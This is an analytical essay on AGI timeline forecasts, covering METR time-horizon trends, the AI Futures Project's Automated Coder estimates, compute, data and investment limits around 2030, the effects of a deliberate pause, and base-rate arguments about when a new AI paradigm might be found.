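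*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human task times affect METR's results. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or is an estimate because nobody succeeded. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

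ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might affect the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished sooner than typical experts. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent growth would look slower than it is. Correcting for this bias would strengthen the case for short timelines. On checkable software tasks, then, the evidence for fast exponential growth is good, even though the estimate of any one model's horizon is rough.

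### From 27 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2, doublings. At 3.6 months each they take about 22 months, so a model with a one-year horizon would appear around October 2028. At the older rate of seven months they take about 43 months, which gives mid-2030. The same sum for other lengths of work, starting from November 2026, gives these dates:

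| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | May 2030 | August 2033 |

Errors in the starting point have little effect on the dates. If the true horizon is half of 27 hours, the dates move back by one doubling time, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 adds about four months at the current rate. The required reliability matters more. At 80% reliability, the horizon in September 2026 is about three hours, so a one-year horizon is 9.4 doublings away and would arrive in July 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling.

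The largest uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay the same. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one year in about 17 months and passes every finite length within three years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists disagreement over this kind of faster-than-exponential growth among the main weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may need less new skill and come faster. But if the compute slowdown arrives first, doublings could take longer instead.

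### Why no horizon is known to equal AGI

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, and its human times come from people new to each task. The tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, which usually involves other people and has no automatic score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a thousandth of software's and grows at the same rate, the field is ten doublings behind, or three years at the current pace.

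It is also unclear what counts as a very long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra thinks most very long projects can be partly divided in the same way. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month's work and has to divide several years' work. If long projects are made up of shorter ones, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to run projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Eighty hours is less than two doublings from 27. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Dividing up a six-month project well enough to do without that understanding might itself take two months.

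So the horizon that amounts to AGI could be a couple of weeks, or it could be infinite. If an AI matched people on tasks of every length, its success rate would not fall to half at any length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves open which finite horizon, if any, would correspond even to the Automated Coder, a milestone narrower than AGI.

Forecasters' guesses about the threshold have moved a lot. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one after Opus 4.6 impressed him. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a horizon of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, would be enough for AI to double the speed of a company's research. Yet METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had already about doubled in speed by October 2026, mostly because of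 AI, when the best public models had horizons of about 27 hours. The guess could be right only if Anthropic had private models about a year and a half ahead of the public ones. It is more likely that AI began to speed up research at a much shorter horizon than six months. This makes the threshold for AGI look less certain too, though guesses about the two thresholds needn't be wrong in the same direction.

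### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence on the last premise is Naam's finding that, at 80% reliability, benchmark results imply horizons 33 to 41 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Naam also compares the internal figures with the horizon of the whole frontier, which he reconstructs as 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

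Part of the larger gap seems to come from the reconstruction. METR's own 80% horizon for the best public models was about three hours that September. Using that figure, the ratios fall to about 15 for OpenAI and 20 for Google. These are still large, and they are consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

If the internal horizon is 33 to 41 times shorter but grows just as fast, it is a little over five doublings behind, and forecasts based on METR's horizons should be about a year and a half later. If Naam is right that the internal horizon is also growing more slowly, the delay would be much greater because it would lengthen every year. But his evidence for slower growth covers only June to October at OpenAI. Employees may also give AI messier work as it improves, which would hold down the measured horizon.

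Naam discusses three objections. The first is that the ECI, on which the reconstructed horizons depend, may not be the ideal measure. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published data of the same quality, and Naam criticises the company for that. The third is that some real tasks may be impossible. If one task in ten is impossible, an AI has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is, no AI could reach 80%. An internal horizon of a few minutes could therefore reflect missing files and impossible requests as well as weak models. Human employees' success rates on the same tasks would help to separate these causes.

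### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the benchmark. By August 2026 the project thought that relying on it had "huge weaknesses". The project's forecasting model now has three ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and each author decides how much weight to give each one (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

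The original method is to choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would have and find the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the second method extends that curve to the revenue expected of a company when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The second method assumes that revenue growth will slow, and uses the current rate of five to seven times a year as its median.

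They give the most weight to coding speedup, or "uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because they have AI. Its advantage is that they can reason about how large it must be when a company has an Automated Coder, which nobody can do for a time horizon. An Automated Coder is by definition better at coding than the company's human engineers, so the speedup at that point must be large.

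The simple version of this method assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because a speedup of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The speedup minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

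All three estimates are open to dispute. An experiment by METR found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, on the other hand, reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Their answers had risen from 1.25 in seven months, and after a correction for an unusually strong model they imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The full model has a median of 32 for the speedup an Automated Coder would give. Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

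| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current speedup is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Current speedup is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs a speedup of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

Even the most sceptical estimate of how useful AI is today delays the Automated Coder by only about two years, because that usefulness is assumed to keep doubling. The dates therefore depend much more on the doubling assumption than on the starting estimate. Most of the evidence for that assumption comes from a short series of surveys at one company. The surveys could still give the right doubling time if employees always exaggerated by the same proportion, but not if they had become more enthusiastic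 over time.

The full model treats the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve that eventually reaches all of them, so the speedup grows faster than exponentially as that share approaches 100%. It also includes changes in the growth of compute and the effect of AI on the pace of research. In the speedup method, the current speedup and its growth rate are inputs, and the model calculates how capable an Automated Coder must be. In the other two methods, that capability is an input set from the trend in horizons or revenue.

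Kokotajlo chose his estimates without working out what dates they would produce, and he was struck that the three methods gave almost the same one. This made him somewhat more confident. But he chose all the estimates himself, and the authors admit that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. The horizon and revenue methods also both use the ECI or effective compute as their scale of progress, so an error in that scale could affect both.

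Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland both adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model might be missing something. Lifland moved his dates later, partly because he thinks a shortage of good training data could slow progress more than it does in the model.

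### The move towards 2027

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier throughout 2026. In April, it moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Its medians for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved about a year and a half earlier. The project had switched to METR's newer measurements, added new models, and shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's.

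The change in November was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast dates were the earliest in the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this to mean that AI alone was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

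They then made new forecasts in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth doing, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. A graph from Anthropic of how far it has automated its research tasks points to late 2027, and employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, whose median was February 2027. Requiring those runs to also match a smaller speedup in May 2026 moved the median later.

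The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. Filtering the old model is especially sensitive to errors in the 1.7 figure. It discards more than 96% of the runs, so if that figure is too high, the forecast comes from the wrong runs. The forecasters say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the August model had been wrong. Readers can't check the original estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

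*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives another interpretation. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may just be the gain from large-scale RL that OpenAI got a year earlier. Coding agents, which people credit for Anthropic's speedup, were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. If nostalgebraist is right, the speedup won't cause further speedups, and the filtered model's date of February 2027 is no longer justified. The forecasts from recent trends would be less affected. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of research taste assumes no further acceleration and still puts a Superhuman AI Researcher before the end of 2027.

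Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The usual range of 5 to 10 years for the scaling scenario, counted from December 2026, runs from the end of 2031 to the end of 2036. Many forecasts that rely on scaling trends now fall before that range starts. At the beginning of 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was still well within it, at January 2035. Some of the newest dates are for the automation of research, which may come before AGI, and many depend on AI speeding up its own development, which the simple argument from scaling leaves out. Even so, the range no longer matches the views of the people who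 extrapolate these trends most carefully. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, which would put AGI at least four years ahead of the range's lower end.

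## Limits on compute, data and money around 2030

A forecast of AGI in 2028 requires the inputs to AI to keep growing for only a year or two more, while a forecast of 2035 has to allow for a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than the world can add chip factories. AI developers have made up the difference largely by taking a growing share of the world's chips, memory, power and capital. Those shares cannot exceed 100%, so this source of growth must eventually run out. For this reason, many people who expect scaling to produce AGI think it will come either fairly soon or much later.

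### Shares that can't keep rising

The leading AI companies still have some room to increase their share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's rate held, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. They may reach the limit sooner, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in the world's total compute also slowed to 2.5-fold a year while the two companies kept quadrupling theirs, they would need all the world's AI compute by about 2029.

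AI's share of chip production is closer to its limit. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips already use around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Once that share doubles, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, have even less spare capacity. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Memory's share of AI chip component costs also rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

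Training runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI attributes a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. But developers would probably do better to wait for newer chips and methods than to train a model for more than about nine months. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027.

Electricity is also a limit, though a less strict one. At current chip sales, AI would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more. Building that many power stations would be slow, but AI companies can outbid nearly everyone for existing power. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so even tripling its electricity bill would add little to the total cost.

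Once these shares stop rising, growth in compute depends on how fast the world can make more and better chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and 80,000 Hours thinks its output might limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would then grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, each year. Training compute now quadruples in a year, but at that rate quadrupling would take more than three years.

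These ceilings are uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that chip supply would allow a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030, but its estimates ranged from 5,000 to 300,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, concluded that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all probably continue until 2030. Growth could still slow soon afterwards.

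### How long investors can keep paying

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes the argument from cost. Nesov estimates the size of the largest training systems every two years:

| Year | Largest training system | Cost to build | Operations in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | not estimated | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4 to 5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
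| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22 to 28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, if the trend holds | not specified | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The systems' raw computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, and their cost grows 2.35-fold. By 2030 one system would cost about $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

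That wait depends heavily on the assumed 1.4-fold growth. One commenter on the post expected 1.56-fold growth because chip factories would keep expanding, and at that rate the wait is about 17 years. Another pointed out that chip designers' profit margins would shrink if demand stopped rising. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would shorten the wait by less than three years.

Spending has grown faster since Nesov wrote. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. A $140 billion training system would be less than a tenth of the 2027 total, so it no longer looks hard to afford. Even $770 billion would be about half of that year's investment.

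But the companies can't go on doubling their investment out of current earnings. In June, Epoch AI calculated that by the third quarter of 2026, five of the largest were on course to invest more than their operations brought in. AI developers' revenue is still much smaller than this investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI was earning at a rate of over $40 billion a year in August, three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's annual rate had passed $47 billion by May. Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, puts frontier AI revenue at around $100 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what the nine cloud companies are investing, though those companies also use their data centres for much else.

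Investors might also slow the growth by waiting for results. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that they would release money in stages and check the returns before each stage. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale would therefore add about a year to the wait, and a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, the date implied by the trend.

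So far, lenders have been less cautious than this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, a programme the company announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders committed much of the money before revenue jumped. They accepted the risk partly because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, agreed to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders wanted 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion that had no such guarantee, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Money therefore looks unlikely to be the first limit developers hit. But most of the loans depend on the credit of a few rich suppliers, who can't guarantee sums that double every year.

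### Text runs out before compute does

Larger models need more text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens it reads. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters is *r*, a developer with *C* operations to spend needs

*D* = √(*rC*/6)

tokens. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as much text. The ratio has also gone up. It was about 20 in a well-known 2022 study, but many current models use only a small part of their network for each token, which saves compute and requires more text. Nesov estimates that *r* could be 240 for such a model. One trained with the 4 × 10²⁷ operations available in 2026 would ideally read 400 trillion tokens, and its successor in 2028 would read 1,400 trillion.

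Developers have far less good text than that. Two models released in 2025 were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Training on the same text up to about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much, so 40 trillion tokens can stand in for roughly 200 trillion. Further repetition helps less, and after about fifteen passes it adds little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held 500 trillion words of unique text, or about 650 trillion tokens, and that this would grow by half by 2030. Most of it is too poor or repetitive to be very useful. Images, video and audio might triple the supply, but nobody has shown that a model learns as much from them as from text.

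Developers can also generate data by having a model solve checkable problems and training the next model on the correct solutions. 80,000 Hours regards this synthetic data as better than most internet data, because each example includes the full reasoning and has a verified answer. A stronger model can solve harder problems, which provides harder examples for training its successor. This method largely removes the data limit for mathematics and code, but not for work that no program can check.

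Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning (RL) would teach models anything new. In one experiment, RL-trained models beat their base models when each had only a few tries at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when given enough tries, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. RL seemed to make models more reliable at what they could already do. If so, the supply of text would still limit their abilities. This is much harder to believe after October 2026, when AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, because a base model is unlikely to have found those proofs in a few hundred tries. Nesov's doubt still stands for skills that are harder to check.

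### An early peak and a long tail

Suppose someone has no idea how much effective compute AGI needs and considers each further tenfold increase equally likely to be enough. The chance of AGI in any year then depends on how many tenfold increases happen that year. The recent twelvefold annual growth amounts to about 1.08 tenfold increases. If compute growth and algorithmic progress each slowed to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, or 0.35 of a tenfold increase, and the yearly chance of AGI would fall by about two thirds.

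The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how this affects a forecast. Each yearly chance is the probability that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't already. The probability of AGI by a given date is therefore one minus the product of the chances that it doesn't arrive in each year up to then. The calculation starts in 2027, and the slowdown happens all at once at the end of 2030.

| Yearly chance of AGI | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 | Year the total passes 50% |
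|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% throughout | 48% | 90% | 98% | 2031 |
| 15% to 2030, then 5% | 48% | 69% | 81% | 2031 |
| 9% throughout | 31% | 73% | 90% | 2034 |
| 9% to 2030, then 3% | 31% | 49% | 63% | 2041 |

In the second row, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year falls from 15% in 2027 to 9% in 2030, drops below 3% in 2031, and then shrinks slowly for decades. The slowdown doesn't change this forecaster's median, but it triples the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, from 10% to 31%. For the more cautious forecaster in the last row, it moves the median by seven years. Two people who disagree only about how likely AGI is in the next four years can therefore have medians a decade apart.

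The usual 5-to-10-year range for the scaling scenario fits this probability distribution badly. If scaling is enough for AGI, the most likely years come before the range begins in late 2031, and much of the remaining probability lies after it ends.

Todd likewise expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall substantially if AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028 to 2032. He gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. He adds that his estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

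### Time horizons under slower growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. They treat a model's horizon as depending on effective compute, and so partly on algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a short adjustment, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow in step,

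growth rate of horizon = *g* × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here *g* is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% increase in effective compute, λ is how strongly experiments speed up the search for ideas, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. All three are constants, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To test whether *g* is constant, they compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they corrected for models that had too little data for their size. The gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models, and they don't consider the test decisive.

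They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. With this projection, one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than the trend implies. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

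The projected dates are now outdated because Whitfill and colleagues assumed that horizons double every seven months. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, public models would reach one-month tasks in 2027, before any slowdown. The faster doubling is also a problem for the theory, because horizons began to grow much faster in 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of compute. The two therefore can't always move in proportion.

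Their rule is still useful for more distant milestones. Suppose the horizon reaches one working year in October 2028, as the recent trend implies, and compute growth then slows from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. The horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 13.5. A horizon of a 40-year career, another 5.3 doublings away, would arrive in late 2034 instead of May 2030.

### What could offset the slowdown

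Better algorithms could make up for scarce chips, and developers are still finding large efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6-fold. But developers find many of these improvements by running experiments, so a shortage of chips would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. On that view, a compute slowdown in 2029 wouldn't be obvious in AI's abilities until 2031 or 2032.

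Rising revenue could pay for more factories. Todd calculates that if frontier AI revenue keeps at least tripling each year, it will reach $10 trillion around 2030. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, so there is plenty of room to spend more. But even with more money, chipmakers can't quickly build new factories or get many more of ASML's machines. Most of the extra capacity would need to be under construction already to be ready by 2030, so suppliers would have had to invest based on revenue forecasts.

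The largest possible offset to these limits is AI that does AI research. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a runaway acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes there is a good chance that a lack of compute wouldn't prevent one. Ege Erdil, in an essay for Epoch AI, puts much more weight on shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. He expects today's economic trends to slow by default, and even without a slowdown, it would take around a decade to automate all remote work.

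### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments could also slow AI on purpose, long before chips or money run short. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement that Wiblin lists among the year's important documents. The signatories want an international effort to develop technical and political ways to manage the speed of frontier development. Someone would still have to decide to use them to slow it down.

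Technical forecasts mostly leave out the possibility of a major pause. Todd's probabilities and the AI Futures Project's dates both assume there won't be one. That assumption is reasonable for estimating what the technology allows, but a forecast of what will happen has to include the chance of a pause. If the forecaster with a 15% yearly chance of AGI up to 2030 also sees a 25% chance that governments halt frontier training from 2028 to the end of 2030, the overall chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 48% to 40%, because a halt would leave only the 15% chance for 2027.

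If companies could keep buying chips during a halt in training, they would restart with a much larger stock, and the halt might only postpone the years of fast progress. If governments restricted chips, growth would be slow even after training resumed. Such restrictions would also be easier to enforce against scaling than against research into new methods, because a frontier training run needs a huge data centre and chips from a single manufacturer, while a small team looking for a new paradigm might need neither. A deliberate slowdown could therefore delay AGI most if scaling is enough to reach it, which people usually consider the fastest scenario.

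## The argument from a missing paradigm to long timelines

People who think AGI needs a new paradigm can mostly leave chip supplies and investors' patience out of their forecasts. What they have to forecast is when someone will have an idea. Many of them conclude that AGI is decades away, and their argument has three premises:

1. Present methods lack something essential to AGI.
2. Researchers will take a long time to find the idea that supplies it.
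3. They will then take a long time to turn that idea into AGI.

Most of the debate is about whether an idea is missing, but that premise alone implies nothing about dates. If researchers found the missing idea in 2027 and needed two years to develop it, AGI would arrive in 2029, earlier than the usual range for the scaling scenario. The wait for AGI is the time it takes to find the idea plus the time it takes to develop it. Either could take decades, but expecting a long wait requires an argument that at least one of them will be slow.

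### How long the next big idea might take

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Scott Alexander estimates the time to discovery from one number, the years since the last comparable advance. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has gone on for some time will probably go on for about as long again. If *t*₀ years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

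P(wait > *t*) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

This follows if today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last advance and the next. There is then an even chance that less than half the gap has passed, which would make the remaining wait longer than the wait so far, *t*₀. The median remaining wait is therefore *t*₀. There is also a one-in-four chance that more than three quarters of the gap has passed, which would make the remaining wait less than *t*₀/3, so the 25th percentile is *t*₀/3. By the same reasoning, the 75th percentile is 3*t*₀.

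Alexander applies the rule to LLMs, which are nine years old, and to deep learning, which is 16. The table adds two other discoveries from his list:

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer and LLMs (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
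| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

So even someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as important as deep learning should put the chance that it is found by about 2031 at 25%. Alexander points out that people who think LLMs will lead to AGI expect it in about three to five years. The need for a new paradigm is therefore no reason to ignore the risk.

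Alexander says less about the long waits that the formula also allows. It gives a 25% chance that nothing as important as deep learning appears before 2074, and a 10% chance that the wait is longer than 144 years. The tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite. Someone who thinks AGI may not come this century can therefore use the formula just as well as Alexander can, but it doesn't support anyone who is sure that AGI is far off.

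### What to count, and whether ideas come at a steady rate

The right row of the table depends on how deep a change AGI needs. LeCun would keep deep learning, so he might count from 2017. Someone who wanted to abandon deep learning would have to count from 2010 or 1967. The median ranges from nine years to 59 depending on the starting year, which the formula doesn't determine.

The count also depends on hindsight. In 2017 few people would have said that the transformer began a new era, and researchers may already have published an equally important idea that nobody has recognised. Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from something other than LLMs, argues that many alternative approaches have been in development for years or decades, and that hardly anyone has heard of them because they don't yet do anything impressive. If one of them is the missing paradigm, it has already been discovered.

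Alexander also has to assume that big ideas arrive at a roughly steady rate. The obvious objection is that researchers find the easy ideas first. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they mature, which keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown faster than any science before it. He therefore regards his estimates as an upper limit on the wait.

The gaps between the advances on his own list have shrunk, from 43 years between 1967 and 2010 to seven, five and then two. But the later advances are also smaller. The 2022 advance, training on human ratings, added a new stage to existing models, and few people would rank it with deep learning.

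Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, centres on this difference. Demski thought there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, partly because AI companies had changed their methods twice in four years. A model that only predicts text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. The first change, training on human ratings, raised that limit because people can recognise a better answer than they can write. The second, training on checkable problems, raised it again because it doesn't rely on human judgment. Demski expected more changes of this kind, since a company whose experiment fails can try something else.

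Tsvi replied that AGI needs a different kind of idea, one that most researchers never have and a lucky few have once in a lifetime, only after a long struggle with the subject. In his view, giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many of these ideas. He also thought the leading companies weren't looking for them. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), has similarly complained that fundamental research outside the mainstream is hard to fund. So the number of people looking for a replacement for LLMs has probably grown much more slowly than the number of AI researchers, though it could rise quickly if LLMs stopped improving.

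New training stages plausibly arrive at a steady rate, because companies pay for them and they have come every few years. Ideas as fundamental as deep learning have been too rare to show whether they do too.

### An estimate from the history of technology

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out a more careful version of this reasoning for AGI as a whole. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI still doesn't exist. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

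Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his framework treats each year as a trial at building AGI. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. After the 64 failures up to 2020, it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Alexander's formula is nearly identical and gives the same result, since 64/(64 + 16) leaves an 80% chance of a longer wait.

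Davidson rejects Laplace's rule because it starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. The rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within a decade. A forecaster who starts that optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 years without success. Davidson compares using the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for another month, when we know that most buildings last much longer.

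He therefore sets a much lower starting chance, based on how long other achievements have taken. Eleven ambitious goals of science and engineering took a median of 75 years, for example, and mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Davidson considers all these comparisons weak, and his best guess is a starting chance of 1 in 300. With a starting chance of 1/*N* and *n* failures so far, the chance of no AGI in the next *m* years is

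(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

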